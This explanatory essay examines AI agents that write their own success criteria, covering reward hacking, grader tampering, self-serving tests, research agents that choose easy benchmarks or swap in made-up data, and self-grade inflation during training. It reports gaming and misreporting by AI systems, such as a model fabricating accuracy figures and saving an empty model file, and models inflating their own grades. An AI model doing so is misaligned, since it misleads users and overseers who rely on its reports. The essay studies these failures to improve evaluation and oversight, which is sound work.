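# AI agents that set their own success criteria, and the separation of executor from evaluator

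## What does it mean for an AI agent to grade its own work?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking actions, whereas a chatbot only answers. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary of work by the intergovernmental body's expert group, gives a definition that covers systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy and use tools as needed. Most current agents are built around a large language model. The model can request an action, such as searching the web, editing a file, running a program or filling in a booking form, and then use the result to choose the next step. Software called the harness passes these requests to the tools, returns the results to the model, hands work from one agent to another where there are several, and decides when to stop. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals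 for AI agents* points out that testing "an agent" means testing the model and the harness together.

In a chat, a person reads each reply and decides whether to ask for more. An agent working overnight has no such reader, so a rule has to determine after each round of work whether it continues. This rule is hard to get right, because the agent might run indefinitely and waste money, or stop before the job is done. Anthropic found that in long coding runs, some models began wrapping up as they neared what they treated as the limit on how much text they can hold.

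In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, a run can end because the user stops it, because the working model judges the work done, because a second, smaller model finds that a condition the user typed in now holds, or because the user's own script decides (Anthropic, *Keep Claude working toward a goal*). *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) argues that who judges completion becomes decisive as runs grow longer and people look in less often. The paper says the simplest answer is the agent itself.

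Any such stopping rule is a small evaluation, and three terms are enough to describe it. The *executor* is the agent that does the task. The *evaluator* is whatever judges the executor's work: a person, a program, another model, or the executor again. The *success criterion* is the stated rule by which the work counts as done or good. (Usage varies. Anthropic's engineers call the executor the "generator", while in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) the generator is the model that writes the criteria.)

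Criteria can be specific. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday online tasks, breaks each request into 7.6 criteria on average. For a flat-hunting request, one criterion is that each property's own listing page supports the quoted rent and availability date, and another is that the recomputed monthly costs stay under the cap. Quite different shortlists of flats can pass, because there is no single right answer to match.

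### Four jobs in one verdict

Suppose the editor of a local newsletter asks an agent for the opening hours of every pharmacy in her county. To judge whether the job is done, someone has to write the success criterion, such as that each entry matches the hours on the pharmacy's own website. Someone has to choose the set of cases, which here is the list of pharmacies the agent should have covered. Someone then has to gather the evidence by comparing the entries with the websites, and someone has to give the verdict.

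The editor could do all of this herself, but then she would hardly need the agent. She could supply the county's licence register as the list and leave the rest to the agent. If she types only a one-sentence request, the agent does all four jobs. Suppose it runs a map search, finds 38 pharmacies and records hours for all 38. It decides that the task is complete when every pharmacy it found has an entry, checks its own table, and reports 100 per cent. The register lists 52 pharmacies, so the agent covered only 73 per cent of them. Its check missed the same 14 pharmacies as its search because the denominator, the full set of cases against which one computes a success rate, came from that search.

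The score could have been misleading even if the agent had done only some of the four jobs. If the editor had written the criterion and a second model had given the verdict, 38 out of 38 would still have looked perfect, because the agent would still have chosen the set of cases. We therefore learn little from hearing that a system has "a separate evaluator" unless we also know which of the jobs the evaluator took over.

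With Claude Code's goal command, the user writes the success condition, and after every turn a small model returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met, or impossible. The working agent neither sets the condition nor judges whether it has been met. But it still gathers the evidence, because the small model cannot run commands or open files and reads only the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to pick conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate, such as a passing test run. An agent's report can still differ from the actual outcome. In an example from Anthropic's guide to evaluations, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but confirming this requires checking the airline's database for the reservation.

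Other designs divide the roles differently. When Anthropic used agents to build whole applications, it had the executor and the evaluator negotiate a contract before any code was written. The executor proposed what it would build and how to verify it, the evaluator reviewed the proposal, and they went back and forth until they agreed. One contract, for the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running application. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), the executor chooses and carries out the operations, while a separate component decides whether the task is complete, using a condition fixed in advance and its own observations of the system. *AEVAL* (2026), a method for testing the reusable instruction files that agents work from, requires the checks to exist before the executor has seen any output, since it is otherwise easy to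 fit the checks to the output.

An agent can hold several jobs at once and still perform well. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, a model wrote a separate rubric (a list of criteria for scoring) for each subtask, then scored attempts against its own rubrics. Average success was 72.26 per cent, within a point of the result with an external judge. A single general rubric for all subtasks did worse, at 67.77 per cent, which supports letting an agent write its own criteria, because it can fit them to the task. Training the rubric-writing against verified outcomes raised success to 74.84 per cent. That gain depended heavily on the verified outcomes, which showed which attempts had really succeeded and so could expose a rubric that scored failed attempts too highly. The pharmacy agent had no verified outcomes to check its criteria against.

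### Gaming, tampering, and writing an unfailable test

The general problem is older than language-model agents. Most of its history comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and learns to make it large. The program receives only this number, even though the designer cares about some result in the world.

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without doing the intended task. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed it among five practical research problems and illustrated it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for not seeing any mess, it might close its eyes. If it is rewarded for using bleach, because bleach use normally goes with cleaning, it might pour the bleach down the drain. *Specification gaming* is a wider term for behaviour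 that meets the literal wording of an objective without achieving its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, reported having collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block upside down instead. In another, a boat in a racing game went round in circles hitting the same bonus targets and never finished the course.

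The terms "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" overlap heavily. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) treats specification gaming as the broader phenomenon and keeps "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at a reward or a measurement, which is roughly how most people use the words. The problem did not go away with better models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 26 first-hand accounts from machine-learning researchers and concludes that modern models can make the old failures worse.

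Three things can go wrong in scoring an executor's work, and each needs a different fix.

**Gaming a fixed grader** means finding a shortcut to pass a test that someone else wrote and that the executor leaves unchanged. The Lego arm did this. So did DeepSeek-R1-Zero in one run of Thaman's benchmark, where the task was to prepare data, train a small predictive model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script and inferred that the script never loaded the trained model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and saved an empty file where the trained model belonged. The submission passed every automated check, and only a recomputation on hidden data exposed it. Across the 13 models Thaman tested, the share of runs with some exploit ranged from zero to 13.9 per cent.

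An executor **tampers with the grader** when it changes the code, data or report that produces the score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward, from gaming, which exploits a faulty reward function that still runs as designed. In the classic case, described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), researchers were evolving programs by selection, scoring each one by how closely its output matched a set of target files. After some generations, many perfect scores appeared at once because one of the programs had deleted the target files.

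**Writing a grader that cannot be failed.** In the pharmacy case, the editor had not written a test, and the agent set a criterion that its work could not fail. The score would have been 100 per cent even if the map search had found 12 pharmacies instead of 38. This differs from exploiting a loophole in someone else's test or tampering with the grader. The criterion was clear, the agent applied it correctly, and the work satisfied it, so an auditor who checked the arithmetic and logs would find nothing irregular. To find the fault, the auditor would have to ask what result would have failed.

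The older literature comes close to this last failure in several places. The robot that closes its eyes has in effect reduced the set of messes that count. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent that must learn whether to gather rocks or diamonds, and that finds it can get more reward by changing its own reward function and avoiding correction. Krakovna and colleagues observe that designers commonly assume the agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. They imagine a traffic system that makes its users easier to satisfy by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. In all these cases the agent has to find a way to influence the standard, whereas an agent with authority to set its own criteria has that influence from the start.

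When an executor's work meets the specification it wrote but misses the intended result, this still seems to count as reward hacking under the definition of specification gaming, which doesn't depend on who wrote the specification. The word "reward" fits less well, because a deployed agent that declares itself finished collects no reward in the training sense; it just gets to stop. Park and Choi bridge the gap by treating the completion verdict as a proxy reward, a stand-in for the real goal that an agent can satisfy without achieving the goal. They also point out that research on reward hacking has mostly dealt with training environments and has not treated the stopping condition of a long-running agent as a reward that someone has to specify. That seems right, so the findings of that research are more a good reason to be suspicious of self-set criteria than direct evidence about them.

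### Honest agents and false scores

A *self-serving evaluation* is one that the executor has shaped in its own favour, whether or not it meant to. Suppose two agents are given the pharmacy task. One runs its map search in good faith and never comes across the licence register. The other finds the register, notices the 14 missing pharmacies and keeps to the shorter list without mentioning them. Both give the editor the same table and report 38 out of 38, so she prints the same incomplete page.

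The US standards agency NIST takes the same view of AI models that cheat in tests. It holds that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model itself intended. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman from the agency's AI centre, gives an example from a cybersecurity benchmark. Agents had to break into a server through a particular vulnerability, but some crashed it with a generic flood of requests, which the grader accepted. At least 4.8 per cent of the logs contained a success of this kind. Those successes are not evidence of skill at exploiting the vulnerability, however the agents understood their instructions.

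Intent is also very hard to establish, which is a practical reason to leave it out. The evolved program that deleted its target files had no intentions. Language models do produce something like a stated motive, and Thaman found explicit written reasoning in 72 per cent of exploit episodes, but the reasoning often presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. In the run that saved an empty model file, the agent described itself as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints", which could be a lie or a bad judgement about what the task required. Plain confusion is common too. *Task-State Governance* (2026), on agents that operate software through its screens, reports that they frequently announce success too early because they mistake sending the "finished" signal for having changed anything. It also guards against agents claiming credit for conditions that existed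 before they began.

Intent does matter for other questions, and NIST calls a model's willingness to go against the spirit of its instructions a separate and important issue. Intent also affects what the editor should do next. If her agent was honest, giving it the register will probably be enough, but otherwise she should do the comparison herself.

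## How can criteria written by the agent guarantee its success?

Criteria that an agent cannot fail, like the pharmacy agent's, rarely look absurd because they come from decisions that every evaluation requires, such as which cases to count or how to treat a crashed run. The problem is that the agent makes those decisions about its own work.

### Dividing by what the agent found

When a task asks for every item of some kind, the measure that matters is *recall*: the number of genuine items found, divided by the number of genuine items that exist. If A is the set of items the agent collected and G is the set of all genuine items, then

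recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|

where the bars stand for the size of a set and A ∩ G holds the genuine items among those collected. The agent knows A but not G. If it knew G, it would have nothing to look for. The pharmacy agent in effect computed |A| / |A| instead, which is always 100 per cent.

Checking that the collected items are genuine changes the score to *precision*, the share of collected items that are genuine, or |A ∩ G| / |A|. This score can fall below 100 per cent, but it still does not count the items the agent missed. An agent can usually raise its precision by deleting doubtful records, which never improves recall.

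Suppose a buyer asks an agent to list every packaging supplier in a region. The agent returns 130 records and reports 130 out of 130 complete. The buyer goes through them and finds that 120 are genuine, while the other ten are duplicates or firms that have closed. Precision is therefore 120/130, or 92 per cent, and she still has no idea of the recall. (The example is constructed. Documented cases of an agent dividing by its own collection in just this way are hard to find, and the nearest ones come from AI systems that do research.)

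To estimate recall, she needs names that did not come from the agent. A trade association gives her a list of 80 verified suppliers, and 24 of them are on the agent's list. If the 80 are a fair sample of all the region's suppliers, the agent found about 30 per cent of them. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 20 to 40 per cent.

We can use the same numbers to estimate how many suppliers exist. If the 120 genuine records make up 30 per cent of the total, the total is 120 × 80 / 24 = 400. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked. The interval for recall implies a total of somewhere between 300 and 600 suppliers. The buyer's two lists together name 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different firms, so if 400 is right, about 224 suppliers are on neither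 list.

The method assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a firm on one is no more and no less likely than other firms to be on the other. That is doubtful here. Large firms have better websites, and they are probably also more likely to join a trade association. If both lists favour them, the overlap is bigger than chance would produce, and the estimate of recall comes out too high. The region might really look like this:

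| | Suppliers that exist | On the agent's list | On the association's list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 100 | 60 | 30 | 18 |
| Small firms | 500 | 60 | 50 | 6 |
| All firms | 600 | 120 | 80 | 24 |

The buyer would see the same 120, 80 and 24 as before, but 600 suppliers exist and the agent found 20 per cent of them. She could correct this by making a separate estimate for each size of firm, which gives 60 × 30 / 18 = 100 large and 60 × 50 / 6 = 500 small. However, an overlap of six is too small for a precise estimate, and the split only helps if size is why the same firms tend to appear on both lists. She could also underestimate recall if the association mainly served firms without websites, because its list would overlap too little with a web search, or if she failed to notice that a firm appears on the two lists under different names.

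Even if the two lists are not independent, the agent's recall cannot be higher than 68 per cent, because the agent found 120 of the 176 genuine suppliers that the lists name between them. An outside list can therefore rule out 100 per cent recall even if it is shorter than the agent's own.

Agents often use the wrong denominator because they were never given the right one. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, attributes much of this to tools, many of which return a first page of results, or a capped number, without reporting what they left out. A better model cannot supply a fact that the tool never recorded. In Zhang's running example, an agent asks a database how many accounts were reachable from a given account in March. The database returns its default page of 100 rows and a total of 343. The agent can safely report 343 accounts, but reporting 100 would be wrong. If it then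 finds that 12 rows on the page meet some further condition, the true count could be anything from 12 to 255, because any of the 243 unseen rows might also meet it. If the database had reported no total, the agent could say only "at least 12".

Zhang would have the system attach such facts to every result and block claims that the facts do not support. This would stop an agent from presenting the first page of a table as the whole table. It would not have helped the buyer, because she is worried about firms missing from the supplier database, and even a complete count of that database would leave them out.

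*FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) scores agents against a list of correct answers that they have no part in choosing. An agent receives the name of a fruit-fly gene and access to 16,898 scientific papers, and has to list what the gene does, where in the body it is active and what other names it has had. Expert curators had already recorded the answers in FlyBase, the reference database for fruit-fly genetics, and the score is recall, the share of those entries that the agent finds. An agent could get perfect recall by listing everything, so only its top-ranked answers count. For gene functions the limit is 30, and each gene has about eight correct answers on average.

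Even so, the researchers had to decide which FlyBase entries to count in the denominator. They removed entries whose evidence was in figures or in papers outside the collection, where the agents could not read it. A language model judged whether the available text supported each entry. This is fair for measuring how well an agent searches the papers it has, but a measure of how complete the resulting gene record is should include the removed entries. At least the removals did not depend on what any particular agent had found.

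### Leaving out the runs that failed

Zhang calls a score computed only over valid outputs "the statistical twin of a count over an incomplete page". Suppose an agent tests its own program on 50 tasks. Ten runs crash, and 32 of the other 40 pass. The agent reports 32/40, or 80 per cent, although it completed only 32/50 of the tasks, or 64 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is accurate for the completed runs. But if the agent also decides which runs were valid, it can raise its score to 100 per cent by attributing all 18 unsuccessful runs to technical errors and reporting 32/32.

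Clinical trials also face this problem. Patients often drop out because the drug made them ill or didn't help, so those who finish tend to have done better than the group as a whole. Under the *intention-to-treat* rule, researchers therefore analyse all patients in the groups they were assigned to, whether or not they completed the treatment. Crashes aren't random either, because long tasks are more likely to run out of time or memory, and an agent is also more likely to get them wrong.

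Some crashes do have external causes, such as an outage at an outside service. In those cases, it is best to run the tasks again. If that is impossible, one can report the range, from 64 per cent if all ten would have failed to 84 per cent if all ten would have passed. Anyone who wants to exclude runs altogether needs a rule that does not depend on the score. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) provides such a rule for a system in which agents use a software product as a customer would, then repair whatever breaks. When a test fails after a change, the failure counts as environmental only if it also occurs on the version from before the change. FLYAOC is stricter and gives a failed or empty run a recall of zero.

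The sample can also exclude known failures before any run. The Kitchen Loop keeps a register of feature and platform combinations known to be broken, and its agents stop proposing tests for them until someone fixes the fault. This avoids a lot of wasted effort, but a high pass rate then covers only the parts of the product not on the register. Roy also tracks the register's length and treats growth without matching repairs as a warning.

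Declining to answer has a similar effect. Suppose an agent guarantees wrong answers to at most 5 per cent of all requests, but answers only 20 per cent of them. Up to 25 per cent (0.05/0.20) of the answers its users see could then be wrong. Zhang therefore recommends reporting the share of requests answered alongside the accuracy of those answers.

### Choosing the measure after seeing the result

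An agent that scores 62 per cent and then sets the pass mark at 60 per cent learns nothing from passing, because it could have set a mark below any score. Choosing among several measures after seeing the results is less crude, since each measure may be defensible on its own. But suppose a piece of work has no merit and each of 20 measures has a 5 per cent chance of making it look good by luck. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

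Picking the best run works in the same way. Imagine ten versions of a program that all have a true accuracy of 70 per cent, each tested on its own set of 100 cases. By chance, their scores will vary with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the best of the ten will typically score around 77. An agent that reports only that score overstates the program's accuracy by about seven points. Testing the same version on fresh cases would bring its score back to about 70.

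Scientists call this p-hacking when they try several analyses and publish the favourable one. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*. In the 51 runs where they could tell when the agent began gaming its research task, the median starting point was 71 per cent of the way through, and in 30 runs it fell in the final third. Agents may have turned to the scoring after trying the task and falling short, but the timing does not establish this, because in 27 of the runs the gaming followed something the agent had come across, such as exposed test answers, and agents may simply come across such things late.

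It is sometimes reasonable to change a criterion after work has begun, because people often find out what they want by looking at a first attempt, a point that Zhang takes from earlier research on evaluation. The buyer might look at her supplier list and realise that she only needs firms that deliver abroad. She will use the list herself, and her change doesn't make the first attempt look any better. But an agent that revises a criterion halfway through its own run can use its results so far to choose a version it will pass. A reader could still give the revised criterion some weight if the agent disclosed the original and tested the work on new cases, but fixing the criteria before the work is simpler.

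### Tests that fit the code

The success criterion for a coding agent is usually a set of tests, which are short programs that run the code on some input and compare the output with the expected result. When one agent writes both the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in both, even though tests look more objective than a written list of qualities because anyone can run them.

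Roy describes three ways this goes wrong. In *happy-path blindness*, the agent tests only the situation it had in mind when it built the feature. In *context leakage*, the agent knows how the code works and makes up for the code's gaps without noticing, for example by supplying a setting a customer would not know about. In the third, the agent cheats by inventing data or reinterpreting what a test requires to make the test pass.

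One of Roy's cases shows that an agent's tests can all pass even when its product doesn't work. The agent built a service for backtesting, which means trying out a trading strategy on past prices. It wrote 38 tests, covering such matters as how the service routed requests and how many jobs it could hold, and all 38 passed. But nobody had started the service and sent it a job. The service would accept a job and immediately fail, because the agent had never connected the backtesting component to any price data. Each test may have been correct, but none checked whether the service could run a backtest.

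Roy is the system's developer and gives no counts for the three failures, so the account shows that they happen but not how often. Roy's headline result is zero regressions (changes that broke something that used to work) across more than 1,094 changes, but the paper counts only regressions that the system's own test suite detected. Agents wrote much of that suite, although its upper levels run the product and measure what changed as a result.

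One way to check a test is to give it something that should fail. The Kitchen Loop does this with deliberately bad inputs. Its quality checks caught only 33 per cent of the items that were true but out of date or of little interest, and the rate stayed there for more than 70 rounds of work. Roy raised it to 100 per cent by writing fixed rules for the patterns the checks had missed. This fixed the known failures, but a perfect score on patterns that already have rules is weak evidence that the checks will catch new patterns.

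Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSPlay*, measured the quality of self-written tests. They had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write programs and tests for problems from four programming benchmarks. Each test paired an input with the output the model expected. On average, only 14.6 per cent of the tests and 19.0 per cent of the programs were correct when checked against the benchmarks' reliable answers. Worse, some wrong programs passed wrong tests, which Hu and colleagues call spurious coupling.

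A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let r be the share of tests that are correct. A correct program passes all of those and none of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is r. A wrong program passes some share a of the correct tests, because it gets the easy inputs right, and some share b of the wrong tests, because it contains the same mistakes. Its pass rate is ra + (1 − r)b. The correct program therefore comes out ahead only if

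r(1 − a) > (1 − r)b

When r is 0.146 and a is 0.4, a wrong program beats a correct one if it agrees with more than about a tenth of the wrong tests (b > 0.10). If r rises to 0.783 and a stays the same, the correct program wins whatever the value of b.

Hu and colleagues reached that second figure for test accuracy without giving the model any reliable answers. Their method runs 16 programs against 16 tests and uses the pattern of passes to judge both. If only a few programs pass a test, the test may share their mistake, so the model writes a new one. The method uses tests that most programs pass to repair the programs that fail them. After up to five rounds, it picks the program with the most passes, and if several tie, it picks one from the largest group that gives the same outputs. The chosen program was correct 33.2 per cent of the time, up from 22.1 per cent. The programs' average accuracy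 improved much less, from 19.0 to 23.3 per cent, so the better tests helped mostly with choosing among them.

The method assumes that correct programs agree with one another and wrong ones fail in different ways. If most of the programs misread the problem in the same way, agreement favours the misreading. The rounds end early when every program passes every test, which a shared misreading can cause just as well as a correct solution can. The method also replaces any test that no program passes, though Hu and colleagues point out that such a test may be a valid hard case that exposes a bug in all the programs. They also find that self-written tests cannot support steady improvement when the model is too weak for the problems, because too few of the tests are right to begin with. Training a model on its own code and tests creates the same coupling between them.

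*ReqEvolve* (Fahim and Ferrari, 2026) uses one model to write the requirements, tests and code. A user types a wish, such as "I want to discover people to connect with", and the system guesses who the user is and what they want without asking any questions. It turns the guess into acceptance criteria, for example that a user with no connections gets an empty list, then writes tests and code and judges the test results. Fahim and Ferrari acknowledge a "collusion risk" in using the same model for tests and code, which they try to limit by giving each role separate instructions and a fresh conversation.

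Before running the experiments, the researchers wrote two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of 72 requests, and a different model judged the results against these rather than the system's own tests. The system met all the criteria in 89.2 per cent of 288 runs, compared with 56.6 per cent without the stage that clarifies the request and writes acceptance criteria. So writing its own criteria helped the system meet the researchers' criteria, much as self-written rubrics helped the agents in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*. No comparison isolates the effect of the precautions against collusion.

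The system scored 93.2 per cent on defective requests, most of which left something out, and 87.5 per cent on well-formed ones. Fahim and Ferrari did not test whether the difference could be chance. They attribute it to vague requests leaving room for more acceptable solutions. If so, an agent that controls its own criteria can improve its score just by writing them loosely.

### Research agents that choose their own benchmark

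An AI system that carries out a whole research project can make every choice described so far. It picks the data, the measure and the run to report, then writes the paper that describes them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems of this kind, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that neither system could have learned the answers in training. The system has to work out whether a row of coloured shapes satisfies a hidden rule. They set up four experiments, one for each way a result might mislead.

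The first concerned the choice of benchmark. Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names to hide the difficulty, and asked the systems to choose four. When they also supplied the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1 per cent of The AI Scientist v2's choices were from the easiest group, compared with 18.0 per cent without those scores. Agent Laboratory's choices didn't depend on difficulty. In 82.4 per cent of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of how the list was ordered. Choosing easy datasets produces high absolute scores, but it isn't obviously self-serving, because a high previous score is also harder to beat.

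To test whether the systems peeked at the test answers, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the labels at random, so a method that did not peek could not be expected to score much above 80 or 70 per cent respectively. Neither system peeked. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the full dataset it had been given with a portion of it or with data it had made up. All five scores were above the ceiling, one by a negligible 0.3 points, and the other four were between 97 and 100 per cent. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the switch.

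This is the closest documented example to the supplier list, since the system chose the cases and then scored itself on them. Nothing suggests that it was trying to cheat. Luo and colleagues think that its internal feedback favours quick solutions, and smaller or artificial datasets are easier to compute with. Agent Laboratory made the same kind of switch twice. In one of those runs it used an invented dataset, giving saved time as the reason in its log, and scored 66 per cent against a ceiling of 70. Data that a system makes for itself does not always inflate its score, but a reader of the paper cannot tell when it has.

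In the experiment on measures, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally reasonable versions of accuracy and arranged the errors in the test data so that one version would give a worse score. They found no sign that either system chose the version with the better score. When a particular measure came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it gave the worse score. The AI Scientist v2 reported something other than the two measures in 30 to 60 per cent of runs, depending on the set-up, and sometimes used one it had devised itself.

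The clearest bias appeared in the choice of which run to report. Good practice is to choose between methods on one set of data and keep the test set for a single final check. Luo and colleagues took groups of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst, and had each system pick one to carry forward. They then swapped the test scores, so that the experiment with the best development results had the worst test score and vice versa. The AI Scientist v2 chose the top-ranked experiment in 82.0 per cent of 200 trials before the swap and 31.5 per cent after it. It had never picked the bottom-ranked experiment before the swap, but afterwards did so in 49.0 per cent of trials. Agent Laboratory's rate of choosing the top-ranked experiment fell less, from 78.5 to 43.5 per cent. Both systems were using the test set to select an experiment, so the selected experiment's test score no longer measures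 how the method would do on new data.

Very little of this is visible in the finished paper. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to spot the four problems from the paper alone, it was right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74 per cent of the time, but it raised false alarms on 30 per cent of the sound projects.

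The study covers two systems and models from 2025, and no one seems to have replicated it directly. Huang and colleagues provide the closest later evidence, with different tasks and 17 newer models. The models received no instructions about whether to cheat. They gamed the evaluation in 30.5 per cent of runs on open-ended research tasks, against 2.9 per cent on tasks that called for a specific working program. On one research task, every model that attempted it built its own evaluation and then graded itself. Huang and colleagues conclude that the type of task explains much more of the variation than the choice of model, as one would expect if opportunity matters more than the agent's character.

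In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem by examining the logs, code and reports of 800 research projects. Seventy of their 100 tasks had no target number, so the agent got no measure of its progress from the environment. They identified 45 kinds of failure. Some cannot be detected from the report alone, such as when an agent claims a result that its code does not produce or describes a method that it never ran. The same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness, even though every project had a final stage in which the agent checked its own report.

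## Why do models give their own work high grades?

A final self-check did not keep false claims out of the research agents' reports, and Anthropic's engineers find that agents tend to praise their own work. The model may have learned to give high grades because training rewarded it for them, or it may judge its own work leniently even without a reward. Taking away the reward would remove the incentive but would not correct this leniency.

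### When the grade is the reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) worked out when a learning agent gains more from manipulating the measurement of its work than from doing the work. They call this manipulation *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats compulsively used electrodes to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains instead of seeking food.

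Their analysis distinguishes two rewards. The *intended reward* depends on the true state of the world, such as how good a summary really is. The *implemented reward* depends only on what the training process observes, such as the score it receives, and is all the agent learns from. The agent can therefore improve the observation either honestly, by improving the world, or by manipulating the observation directly.

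For rewards between 0 and 1, Africa and Ting assume that a manipulating action is available in every situation and always brings a reward of 1, and that honest actions bring an average reward of at most r, which is less than 1. Their lemma states that manipulating is then always the better choice.

The proof is short. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ (at least 0 and less than 1) for each step of delay. An agent that manipulates at every step collects

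1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

and no strategy can beat this, because no step can pay more than 1. Now suppose the agent acts honestly once and afterwards does whatever pays best. It gets at most r for the honest step and at most γ/(1 − γ) for everything that follows. If it had manipulated at that step as well, it would have got 1 + γ/(1 − γ). The advantage of manipulating is therefore at least

[1 + γ/(1 − γ)] − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r

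which is more than zero. If honest work earns 0.8 at best, manipulating is worth at least 0.2 more. The worse a model is at its task, the more it gains.

This conclusion follows largely from the assumption that the agent has a free and reliable way to get full marks. Random checks would change the result. If an inspector checks a random share q of the steps and gives zero for any manipulation found, manipulating earns an average score of 1 − q, so it is worthwhile only if 1 − q is more than r. Checking slightly more than a fifth of the steps would deter an agent that can score 0.8 honestly, but deterring one that can score only 0.05 honestly would require checking more than 95 per cent.

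The assumptions hold almost automatically when a model's own grade is its reward. In each round the model produces an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and it can always write 1. The quality of the answer doesn't affect the reward, since nonsense graded 1 gets the same reward as an excellent answer graded 1. The lemma therefore predicts inflated grades, but not necessarily bad work.

The lemma describes the best strategy, but a real training run might not find it. To test this, Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each task also had an external score. For the summaries, this was ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording overlaps with a reference summary. The experiment had three conditions.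 Grade inflation is the average self-assigned grade minus the average external score.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Source of the reward | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score | n/a |
| Honest | Yes | External score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed at about 0.05, compared with an external score of about 0.20 in the Control condition. Grade inflation in the Selfgrade condition was much lower on film reviews, at about 0.20. In the Honest condition, inflation was close to zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right in the Selfgrade condition while inflating its grades, as expected if the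 reward neither encourages nor punishes good work.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so the difference of 0.37 between them on summaries must come from the reward. The external score was so low in the Selfgrade condition that some of this difference probably reflects worse summaries rather than higher grades. The other 0.55 was present even though the grade was not rewarded. I would not read all of that as overconfidence, because a good one-sentence summary can share few words with the reference. A model that gives such a summary 0.7 may just be using a different scale.

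Both models are tiny by current standards, the tasks are simple, and writing a high number is about the easiest manipulation possible. Africa and Ting acknowledge that larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so more subtly. They also warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it, even if the grades are not part of its reward, which their experiment could not test.

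### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

The Honest condition took its reward from an outside source, which helps only if the agent cannot influence that source too. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for a training method that would still work if the agent could influence every source of feedback.

In approval-based training, a supervisor scores how desirable an action is, taking its later consequences into account, and the agent learns to prefer actions with high scores. Ordinarily the supervisor scores the action the agent has just taken. If that action also corrupts the score, the agent gets a high score for the corruption, and training makes it more likely. Under *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from the same set of probabilities. It carries out one and asks the supervisor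 to score the other. Training then adjusts only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

Suppose an agent can either do its task, which deserves a score of 5, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score it receives. The agent currently tampers half the time.

| Action | Score it deserves | Average score in ordinary training | Average score with decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
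| Do the task | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In ordinary training, tampering appears five points better than doing the task. With decoupling, the agent still tampers half the time, but the bonus from tampering is equally likely to land on either question. This raises both averages by five points, so doing the task still scores higher by its true margin, and the agent learns to do it.

The general proof uses the same idea. Let δ(k) be the true score of the action k that the agent asks about, c the corruption, and π(k) the probability of choosing k. On average, training moves the agent by (δ(k) + c) × ∇log π(k), where ∇log π(k) is the direction of change that makes k more likely. Since c depends on the action taken, which is independent of k, its average contribution is

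average(c) × average(∇log π(k))

The second average is always zero, which leaves only the true scores. Probabilities add up to 1, so the agent cannot make every action more likely at once, and the directions cancel out.

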